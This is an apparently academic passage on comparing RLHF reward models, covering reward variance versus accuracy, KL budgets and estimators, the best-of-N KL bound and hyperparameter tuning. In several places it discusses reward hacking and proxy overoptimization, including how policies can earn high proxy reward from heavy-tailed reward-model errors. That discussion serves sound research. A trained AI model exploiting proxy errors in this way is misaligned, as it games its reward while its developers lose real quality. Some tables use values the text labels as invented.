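Razin and colleagues used the same 5,000 responses to normalize the scores and to measure the variance. Each reward model's total variance over these responses is therefore 1, and the reported variance is the share that lies among responses to the same prompt. For the 100% proxy, this share is 63%, and the other 37% is variance between the average scores of different prompts.

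Rescaling all scores by the same factor can't change this share, but adding a constant to every score for a prompt can, even though it doesn't affect the optimal policy. A reward model can thus have a higher reported variance than another because its average score varies less from prompt to prompt, even if it separates responses no better. The centering penalty used to train the five proxies may be one reason they all have a higher variance than the gold reward.

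Reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward, but part of that correlation comes from the units. If a policy's responses improve by one standard deviation of the scores within each prompt, the normalized proxy reward rises by 0.79 when the variance is 0.630 and by 0.33 when it is 0.111. The correlation with gold reward avoids this problem because the gold reward has the same units for every policy.

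Three repeats with Pythia-1B gave weaker correlations between variance and gold gain. The Pearson correlation was 0.41 with the same design, 0.39 with another gold reward model, and 0.26 when the initial policy was instead fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. In the last case, all five trained proxies had variances between 0.685 and 0.755. Razin and colleagues suggest that this narrow range made variance less informative.

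In the repeat with within-prompt normalization, every proxy started training with the same average variance, but the original variance figures still predicted the gain in proxy reward. Differences in average variance therefore can't have caused the differences in gain. The original figures were probably correlated with something else that did, such as how many prompts gave a useful signal or how easily the policy could learn what the proxy preferred.

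### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

In the table, replacing half of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the initial policy lowered off-policy accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and raised on-policy accuracy by 5.3 points. The resulting proxy produced the largest gold gain after one epoch. Replacing all of the pairs raised on-policy accuracy by a further 2 points but lowered off-policy accuracy by 12.8.

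A benchmark made from UltraFeedback would have ranked the 0% proxy first among the five trained ones, although its policy gained the least. This proxy also came last when the experiment was repeated with Pythia-1B, again judging by the reported rank correlations. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

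The policy's responses change during training, so on-policy accuracy at the start is not the accuracy that matters throughout. The 100% proxy was the most accurate of the trained proxies on the initial policy's responses, but it came third. One possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that training soon produced responses less like the initial policy's, and that broader preference data helped on these.

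### Public reward models and other policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six initial policies with four public reward models, using RLOO for two epochs and normalizing the scores. The policies came from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and two of them were Meta's instruction-tuned models. The table gives the gain in gold reward, and its last two columns give correlations calculated from the reported figures.

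| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 | −0.56 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 | −0.31 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
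| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

On-policy accuracy predicted the gold gain better than variance did for all six policies, which is the opposite of the result in the main experiment. However, four reward models are very few for a correlation, and the same four appear in every row, so the rows are not independent tests. Much of the difference from the main experiment is due to RM-Gemma-2B. It had the highest variance and the largest gain in proxy reward with every policy, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy and never produced the largest gold gain.

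The public reward models also differed much less in variance than the six proxies did. For any one policy, the highest variance was at most 1.4 times the lowest, which changes the bound in Theorem 1 by no more than 12%. Variance can be a poor guide to choosing among ordinary reward models even if it matters a great deal when it is close to zero.

The best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B led by 0.040 with Llama-3.2-1B SFT but came last with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The standard deviation across three runs was between 0.003 and 0.017, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The dependence on the policy agrees with the conclusion of Theorem 3, but there is only weak evidence that variance causes it. RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had similar on-policy accuracy, and the one with the higher variance produced the larger gold gain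 for four of the six policies, which could easily happen by chance.

The variances depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had a variance of 0.644 on responses from Llama-3.2-1B SFT and 0.336 on responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the other three reward models had a similar drop. A leaderboard that lists a single variance for each reward model would therefore mislead anyone training a policy other than the one used to measure it.

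Razin and colleagues repeated the test on three of the policies with GRPO, which divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. With Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B's lead disappeared, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. As under RLOO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was best with Pythia-1B SFT, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest gain in proxy reward with all three policies, even though GRPO removed differences in spread from the training signal. Its high variance therefore can't fully explain why policies raised its score so easily. The units of the proxy reward may account for some of the effect.

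### Later work on variance

Some later papers state the result more strongly than the experiments allow. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) credits Razin and colleagues with establishing that variance is a more significant factor than accuracy. Their theorems show the weaker claim that accuracy is not sufficient, and the results with public reward models suggest the opposite of what the 2025 paper reports.

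*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group, used a wider set of 13 reward models to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each policy, it measured how well several forms of accuracy correlated with the gain in gold reward. A new form, harm-aware accuracy, does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses all score below the policy's average reward, because training generally won't make such responses more likely. It usually predicted gold gains better than ordinary accuracy, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training. These results support the view that rankings alone miss something important, but they don't establish that the missing factor is variance.

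The follow-up's result about policies that stall around mediocre responses also gives a case where lower variance is better. Suppose the initial policy gives the best response with probability 1%, a mediocre one with 10% and bad ones otherwise, and the gold reward scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. The gold reward's variance is about 0.32. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 has a variance of only 0.04, but if the best response is rare enough at the start, training on the proxy reaches a near-maximal gold reward sooner than training on the gold reward itself. High variance helps the policy improve early, but the policy may do so by moving toward the mediocre response instead of the best one.

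*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, treating reward variance as the source of contrast between responses in GRPO and RLOO. If the policy passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Even a perfect checker therefore produces low variance on prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy. In that case, low variance reflects the match between the prompts and the policy more than the quality of the reward.

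### Confounder or part of quality

Average variance behaves largely like a training setting. A developer can raise it for any reward model whose scores vary at all by multiplying the scores, but this weakens the effective KL penalty. Average variance is a confounder when reward models differ in it only because their scores are in different units.

How reward variance is distributed across prompts depends on both the reward model and the policy, and rescaling doesn't change it. Suppose reward model A has a variance of 1 on every prompt, while B has a variance of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both average 1, but B provides no training signal on the prompts where its variance is 0. Multiplying B's scores only widens the gaps on the other half. One way to measure how evenly the variance is spread is to square the average standard deviation and divide it by the average variance,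 which gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B at any scale.

The variance within one prompt can also come mostly from a few responses. If one response in 100 scores 10 points above the others and the rest tie, the variance is about 1, but in RLOO with two responses per prompt, 98% of the sampled pairs give no signal from the reward model. Another reward model could have the same variance and score the two responses differently in almost every pair.

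Neither pattern is always a defect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry reward model can express disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Low variance on a prompt may correctly reflect that people have no clear preference among the policy's responses. High variance may come from random errors, which spread the scores apart and lower on-policy accuracy.

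Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying rewards by a constant did not change their trends. They expect such scaling to help little because sampling noise dominates the gradient estimates from a low-variance reward model, and the multiplication amplifies that noise too.

Normalizing every reward model to an average variance of 1 on the initial policy's responses removes differences in units and in how widely the models separate responses overall. It does not change how unevenly each model's variance is spread across prompts and responses. Whether this normalization is the right control depends on the comparison.

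- **Fixed recipe.** Researchers should use this normalization only if the recipe already includes it, because otherwise the spread of the raw scores is part of what the comparison measures.
- **Matched KL.** The normalization is appropriate here. At the optimum, rescaling the scores moves the policy along the same sequence of policies that changing β would produce, so it affects how far the policy moves but not the best gold reward available at a given KL divergence. Normalizing first also makes it easier to bring every run to the same divergence.
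- **Tuned.** The normalization is also appropriate here, because a wide enough search over β and the learning rate would compensate for most differences in average variance anyway. Normalizing first gives every reward model a search range centred on a similar effective scale.

Reward models A and B still give very different training signals after both are scaled to an average variance of 1, so a researcher who wants to isolate accuracy has to equalize more of the score distribution. Standardizing scores separately for each prompt, or replacing them with win rates, does this but also discards correct information about which prompts matter.

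## The KL budget: equal coefficient, equal steps or equal divergence

Two policies can end up at very different KL divergences from the initial policy even with normalized rewards and identical training settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues normalized rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial policy's responses. Runs with the same β and different random seeds still sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare.

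If one policy has moved 5 nats and another 30, the first may not have reached its peak gold reward while the second is already past its own.

### What a shared coefficient equalizes

At the optimum, a small further increase in KL divergence would raise proxy reward by β per nat. With a shared β, every policy therefore ends at a point where an additional nat would add the same amount of proxy reward, whatever the policy's total divergence.

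Suppose the scores of the initial policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With KL coefficient β, the optimal policy raises the average score by s²/β, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). If β = 0.25, the divergence is 2 nats for s = 0.5, 8 nats for s = 1 and 18 nats for s = 1.5.

Normalization removes differences in s, but the shape of the score distribution also affects the divergence. Suppose another reward model gives half of the responses a score of 1 and the other half a score of −1. Its standard deviation is also 1, but the most its optimal policy can do is move all probability to the upper half. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however small β is. At β = 0.25, two normalized reward models with the same variance would produce policies 8 nats and 0.69 nats from the reference policy.

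Real runs may also stop well before the optimum. With β = 0.05 and s = 1, the formula for normal scores gives a divergence of 200 nats at the optimum. A run of ordinary length would probably end long before that, so its final divergence would depend mostly on how fast the policy moved.

### What a shared number of steps equalizes

Giving every run the same number of steps equalizes the number of prompts, sampled responses and calls to the reward model. If the reward models have the same size and the responses stay about equally long, it also roughly equalizes compute.

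Training two policies for the same number of steps doesn't ensure that they end up equally far from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose it grows by 0.010 per step with one reward model and by 0.013 with another. After 400 steps, the KL divergences are 16 and 27 nats, so a 30% difference in growth rate produces a 69% difference in divergence.

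How fast the KL divergence grows also depends on the policy and the algorithm. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. They also point out that PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows its movement away from the initial policy. Two laboratories using different limits would reach different divergences in the same number of steps.

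### Ways to match the divergence

Ziegler and colleagues solved the problem of unequal distances by adjusting β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. After each batch, their controller computes

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t).

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. This avoids sudden jumps in the objective, but the policy can move well past the target before the penalty is strong enough to bring it back.

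An adaptive KL controller can spoil a run. In a PPO experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the controller started from β = 0.05 and the reward began to fall partway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty dominated the reward. A researcher who uses such a controller to compare reward models should therefore check that each run settled near the target KL and record its final β.

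A looser method is to cap the final KL divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined an adaptive controller with a search over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4. It discarded every run that finished above 20 nats because such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. A cap removes the worst cases, but the remaining runs can still differ widely in divergence, since runs that end at 3 and 19 nats both pass.

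The second way to match is to train several policies with each reward model, using a different fixed β for each policy, and plot each finished policy's reward against its KL divergence. The researcher can then interpolate between runs to estimate the reward at any KL value in the range. The highest reward attainable at each KL value is called the reward–KL frontier, and the best runs in a sweep give a lower-bound estimate of it.

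A sweep over the KL coefficient β takes many training runs, and its results can be noisy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) ran one for two training algorithms in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* and found that reward did not rise steadily with KL divergence. They drew smoothed curves through the points and attributed most of the differences between the algorithms to noise. Sweeping six reward models over five values of β with three seeds each would take 90 runs, and even then small gaps between the curves might not be meaningful.

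The third way is to compare saved checkpoints at a common KL value. One run per reward model and seed then gives a whole curve, so the same six reward models need only 18 runs. However, the checkpoints come from the middle of a run, when the learning rate may still be high, so a run designed to finish at that KL value might produce a somewhat better policy.

Comparing runs at a common KL value also works well only if the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted reward against KL divergence during training for two ways of giving a policy the same reward. The standard method gave it all at the end of the response, and the other spread it over the tokens. Both used the same KL target. The standard method's path was hook-shaped because the policy first moved too far and then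 came back as training converged, so it passed through some KL values twice, with different rewards. Chan and colleagues note that stopping training at a given KL value could end such a run too early. When comparing reward models, it is better to keep training past the common value and to report whether the reading comes from the outward or the returning part of the path.

Changing how a finished policy is sampled also changes its KL divergence. *LIRE* (2024) drew its reward–KL curves by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favors its most likely tokens. This needs no additional training, but the curve shows the effect of making one finished policy more or less random, which may differ from the effect of training the policy more or less against the reward model.

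When the divergence of interest is small, the researcher can skip training. Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function for one of their tasks, so they could calculate the optimal policy and estimate its reward and KL divergence by sampling. To do the same for a proxy, the researcher samples many responses from the initial policy, gives each a weight proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and takes the weighted average of their gold rewards. Repeating this at several values of β estimates the optimal policy's gold reward at several KL values. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the weighted sample can't represent a KL divergence above log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that because a few responses receive nearly all the weight.

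### Gold-reward curves that cross

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe how the gold reward changes with KL divergence. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold reward of the initial policy to zero. For best-of-N sampling the gold reward is

R(d) = d · (α − β′ · d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d · (α − β′ · log d).

Here α and β′ are constants fitted separately for each reward model and method, and β′ is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β′ makes it flatten and fall sooner. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β′) in best-of-N and at log d = α/β′ − 1 in reinforcement learning.

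The best-of-N formula, chosen using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), also fitted later results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Versions with a finite slope there either fitted worse or needed another constant. The curve should therefore not replace measurements at low KL.

A related theoretical result supports using the square root. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the improvement in expected true reward over the initial policy cannot exceed a limit that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so quadrupling the divergence at most doubles this limit.

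Suppose we use two reward models in reinforcement learning, A with α = 0.5 and β′ = 0.1, and B with α = 0.6 and β′ = 0.2. These invented values give the following gold rewards.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 1.48 |

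B is better at 4 nats and A is better at 25. The curves cross where 0.5 − 0.1 · log d = 0.6 − 0.2 · log d, so log d = 1 and the KL divergence, d², is e² ≈ 7.4 nats. Two researchers who matched KL correctly, one at 4 nats and the other at 25, would report opposite rankings. If they published the curves, readers could see that the two results are consistent.

Reward models that differ only in size might keep the same ranking at any practical KL budget. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, the fitted curves for reward models of different sizes differed only in β′. Under their formula, two curves with the same α meet at 1 nat, and beyond that point the curve with the smaller β′ is always higher. Reward models that differ in their data, base model or training method may also have different values of α, so their ranking may change with the KL budget.

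### Whether the penalty changes the curve

A sweep over β and measurements taken during training produce the same gold-reward curve only if the KL penalty does not change how gold reward varies with KL distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2B policy with a 1.2B reward model under several KL penalties. They found that gold reward depended only on this distance. A higher penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, so they compared its effect to early stopping.

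At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards than those trained without one, but their gold rewards were not measurably higher. All of the additional proxy reward appears to have come from errors in the proxy. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. Someone comparing reward models by plotting proxy reward against KL could mistake this effect for an improvement.

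They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also tested only one policy size and one reward model size. If the result holds for a given pipeline, researchers can train once with each reward model and measure the gold reward throughout the run. If it doesn't, they have to use the same matching method for every reward model, and the ranking may apply only to that method.

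Even if a KL penalty acts only as early stopping, it could produce the pattern found in an earlier experiment in a similar setting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with coefficients of 0 and 2. With a coefficient of 2, the policy would hardly move, and with 0 it could go past its peak before training ended. Distinguishing a benefit of the penalty itself from a benefit of stopping earlier would require comparing the ratings at equal KL divergence.

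Later results show that the implementation of the KL penalty can matter. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained policies to write positive movie reviews with two estimators of the penalty's gradient. They trained 18 policies with each estimator, with β from 0.01 to 0.1. The less noisy estimator produced 76% of the policies on the combined reward–KL frontier, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. This frontier used the reward that the policies were trained on, so it does not test Gao and colleagues' claim about the gold reward. But the result does show that comparisons between two reward models should use the same KL gradient estimator.

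The β sweep by Raychev and colleagues also doesn't settle the question, because its records contain no reliable KL values. A direct test would be to train policies on several reward models, with and without a KL penalty, and plot each policy's gold reward against accurately measured KL divergence.

### Measuring the divergence

A stated KL budget of 8 nats is ambiguous because some training programs report the total for a response and others report an average per token. The KL divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, as Brown and colleagues point out. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token response uses 6 nats and a 600-token response uses 12. Matching policies per token therefore gives the policy with longer responses a larger total budget, while matching them per response gives that policy a smaller budget for each token.

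The reported KL divergence is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used and can hide differences between policies. One policy might move 8 nats on every prompt, while another moves 2 nats on half of the prompts and 14 on the rest, and both would average 8. A policy may also move further on the prompts it was trained on than on new ones. Researchers should measure every policy on the same held-out prompts, and preferably report the spread across prompts.

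The sampling settings have to match as well. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature below 1, which makes a model sample its most likely tokens more often. They built this temperature into the initial policy before training, so the KL divergence compared the distributions the models sampled from. If a researcher samples the trained policy at temperature 0.7 but calculates its probabilities at temperature 1, the result is not the KL divergence of the policy at either temperature.

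Even with all of this fixed, nobody can calculate the divergence exactly, because doing so would require a sum over every possible response. The simplest estimator samples responses from the trained policy and averages

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

This Monte Carlo estimator is correct on average but noisy. Each sampled response that is less likely under the trained policy than under the initial one contributes a negative number. A small sample can therefore give a negative estimate, even though the true KL divergence is never below zero.

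Many training libraries avoid this with a formula John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero in theory and makes every estimate at least zero, but it can be very large. If the initial policy was e¹⁰ times as likely as the trained policy to produce a sampled response, the log-ratio is −10 and the formula gives about 22,000, so that one response would dominate the average.

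Amini and colleagues instead use a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. They sample responses from the trained policy, calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. This estimator uses the probabilities of every possible next token, rather than only the sampled token as the simple estimator does. Like the simple estimator, it is correct on average, but it cannot be negative and never has a higher variance. The models already calculate the next-token probabilities when they process a response, so the method adds little computation.

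They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive movie reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the estimated KL divergence, in nats, and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's formula | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
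| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator cuts the standard deviation by about 30%. Schulman's formula gives a result that is too low and far noisier. Amini and colleagues attribute the low result to numerical instability in calculating the added term, and the noise to that term's very large variance. Two researchers could report 6.3 and 6.8 nats for the same policy just because they used different formulas.

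For a final measurement on hundreds of prompts, the simple estimator is probably accurate enough, since its standard deviation of 0.16 nats is only about 2% of 6.76 nats. Noise is a bigger problem during training, when an adaptive controller may use only one batch at a time. With 64 responses instead of 512, the standard deviation would be about 0.45 nats if the responses were equally variable. This error also matters when reading a curve at exactly 4 nats, especially where the gold reward is changing quickly.

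### The best-of-N formula

For best-of-N sampling, the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives an upper bound on the KL divergence without any estimation. Gao and colleagues use it as an exact value, but it is exact only when the initial policy never gives the same response twice.

To derive it, rank all possible responses to a prompt by their scores, and let u be the probability that the initial policy gives a lower-scoring response. If every individual response is very unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random response. The best of N then has the density N · u^(N−1), and its KL divergence is

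E[log(N · u^(N−1))] = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because log u averages −1/N for the best of N.

When a response has a substantial probability of its own, it covers a range of values of u. Grouping outcomes together never increases a KL divergence, so the true value cannot exceed the formula's. For example, if the initial policy assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, best-of-2 produces the better one with probability 0.75. The KL divergence is then 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence in this example never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69.

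The true KL divergence can also depend on the reward model. If the initial policy gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, the divergence for best-of-4 is 0.22 nats when the reward model prefers the rare response and 0.10 when it prefers the common one. The formula gives 0.64 in both cases. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* likewise calls the KL result for best-of-N a bound, and cites an analysis by Beirami and colleagues.

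The formula should be nearly exact for responses of several hundred tokens, because the same text rarely appears twice. Repeats are more common when answers are short or sampled at a low temperature, and equal N then does not guarantee equal KL. In those cases, the researcher can estimate each reward model's actual divergence from the frequencies of the repeated responses.

Best-of-N is still a convenient way to compare reward models over a range of KL values. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* to compare an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with their own, which builds its score from a small number of non-negative features. They report that the Bradley–Terry model suffered from reward hacking as the KL divergence grew, while theirs remained aligned with the gold reward. A test at a single small N, where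 the KL is also small, might have missed this difference.

### Objections to matching KL

Two policies can diverge equally from the initial policy but change their behavior in different ways. One can reach 8 nats by giving more accurate answers and another by giving longer ones. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to adjust how much they reason, shows that a KL budget still limits how much the expected length of the reasoning can grow, because very long responses are rare under the initial policy and making them common increases the KL.

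This limit is too loose to make the lengths equal. Suppose the initial policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats can then average up to 300 + 100 · √(2K) tokens, which is 700 tokens at 8 nats. Another policy at 8 nats could still average 300. Researchers should therefore report average length next to each KL value and, if the gold evaluator favors long responses, adjust its scores for length.

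Policies with equal KL and equal reward can also differ in quality. Brown and colleagues found similar reward–KL curves for their two algorithms, but a language model judge consistently preferred one algorithm's responses. The evidence is weak because the judge compared responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, but it still supports measuring the outcome with something other than the training reward.

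Heavy-tailed errors cause a more serious problem. A reward model has heavy-tailed errors if extreme overestimates, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the initial policy gives a useless response with probability e⁻²⁰. Raising that probability to 1% adds only about 0.14 nats to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives the response a score of 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by 10 with almost no change in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the initial policy. With light-tailed errors, optimal policies become increasingly useful as the penalty weakens.

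A small KL budget therefore does not guarantee that a high proxy reward reflects real improvement. A matched-KL comparison based on gold reward would still reveal the failure, because the affected policy would have gained little or no gold reward at that KL value. Kwa and colleagues also searched for heavy-tailed errors in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error, though they caution that future rewards could be different.

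Light tails do not rule out a decline in gold reward during real training. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold reward, but gold reward still declined in their experiments. They attribute most of the decline to the policy moving to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors are different. Measurements near the initial policy may therefore be a poor guide to the later part of a curve.

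In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it. Best-of-N stays close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous one. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward. Proxy reward is therefore a reasonable measure of progress for comparing two algorithms with the same reward model. It cannot replace KL for comparing reward models, because the same increase in score means different things for different proxies.

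The choice of budget can favor one reward model. In the invented example, a budget of 4 nats favors B, and one of 25 nats penalizes it. A researcher who chose the budget after seeing the curves could therefore choose which reward model wins. To prevent this, the researcher can fix a range of KL values in advance and report the whole curve over that range, with its uncertainty. The range could, for example, extend up to the divergence that the developer's normal training runs reach.

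Matching KL can also hide a real advantage in training speed. If a policy reaches 8 nats in 100 steps with one reward model and in 400 with another, a comparison at 8 nats leaves out that difference. Reporting the number of steps at each KL value makes it visible.

A developer may also have no reason to care about KL divergence as such, since moving far from its starting point does not by itself make a policy worse. If the developer can train for as long as the gold reward keeps rising, the peak of each curve matters more than its height at a shared KL budget. On the invented curves, this favors A, which is still improving at 54.6 nats, where B peaks.

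## Shared or separately tuned hyperparameters

Poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size, β and number of training steps, can keep a policy from reaching the highest gold reward its reward model could give it. A study can use the same values for every reward model or tune them separately for each one. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the best β differed between two of their reward models, so the choice of β affected how much better one appeared than the other.

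### Four reward models and two values of β

Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 2 13B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. They built four reward models from Tulu 2 models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of six preference datasets. They evaluated the policies by their average score on 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before PPO, Tulu 2 13B SFT averaged 56.8.

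| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | β in PPO | Policy average | Policy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 0.05 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 0.05 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 0.0325 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 0.0325 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The RewardBench scores span almost 19 points and the highest best-of-16 gain is nearly double the lowest, but the policy averages span only 1.2 points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest policy average. Only the 70B UltraFeedback model beat the 13B UltraFeedback model, by 0.6 points, mostly from GSM8K. This lead may be noise, since Ivison and colleagues report averages of both 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same setup.

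Ivison and colleagues chose the two values of β from pilot runs that tried 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. They also swept β for the two UltraFeedback reward models. With the 13B model, the policy's average score fell sharply as β shrank. The policy trained with the 70B model held up better at smaller values, and at a small β it outscored the 13B model's policy at any β. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings on reward model size.

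The 0.6-point gap is therefore between reward models that each used a β suited to them. A shared β would have given a different gap. In the table below, only 62.2 and 62.8 are measured averages. The other values are invented to follow the pattern that Ivison and colleagues describe.

| Shared β | 13B reward model | 70B reward model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.0325 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 1.4 |
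| 0.025 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 57.0 | 61.5 | 4.5 |

A researcher who fixed β at 0.05 for both reward models would conclude that the larger one makes almost no difference, while a researcher who fixed it at 0.01 for both would conclude that it makes an enormous difference.

Even the separately tuned gap is uncertain. The 13B model did best at β = 0.05, the highest value tried, so a higher β might have suited it better and narrowed the gap. The sweep also left out the two reward models trained on the mixture, which received the β chosen for their size. The 13B mixture model's poor result, despite its RewardBench score of 79.8, could partly be due to using a β tuned for a different reward model.

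The best β also depends on the outcome measure. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the policy's responses with those of a reference model, scores were highest at the lowest β in the sweep, but GSM8K accuracy dropped. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the AlpacaEval 2 scores rose because their reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing them harder also produced responses that GPT-4 rated more highly. Tuning β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore have selected a policy that was worse at mathematics.

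Published sweeps of β for each of several reward models still seem rare, so most of the evidence that the best β depends on the reward model comes from this one pair.

### What normalization fixes

Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the scores. They report that their PPO runs were robust to differences in the reward models' output ranges, but some of the difference in the best β could still come from the scale of the scores. The best β for the 70B model, 0.0325, is 65% of the best β for the 13B model, 0.05. If the 70B model's scores also had 65% of the spread of the 13B model's, the two values would impose the same effective penalty, and normalizing the scores would give both models the same best β.

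The difference could also be larger than it looks. If the 70B model's score spread was instead 1.5 times the 13B model's, β = 0.0325 would have about the same effect with the 70B model as β = 0.022 with the 13B model. The spread of each model's scores on the initial policy's responses would distinguish these cases.

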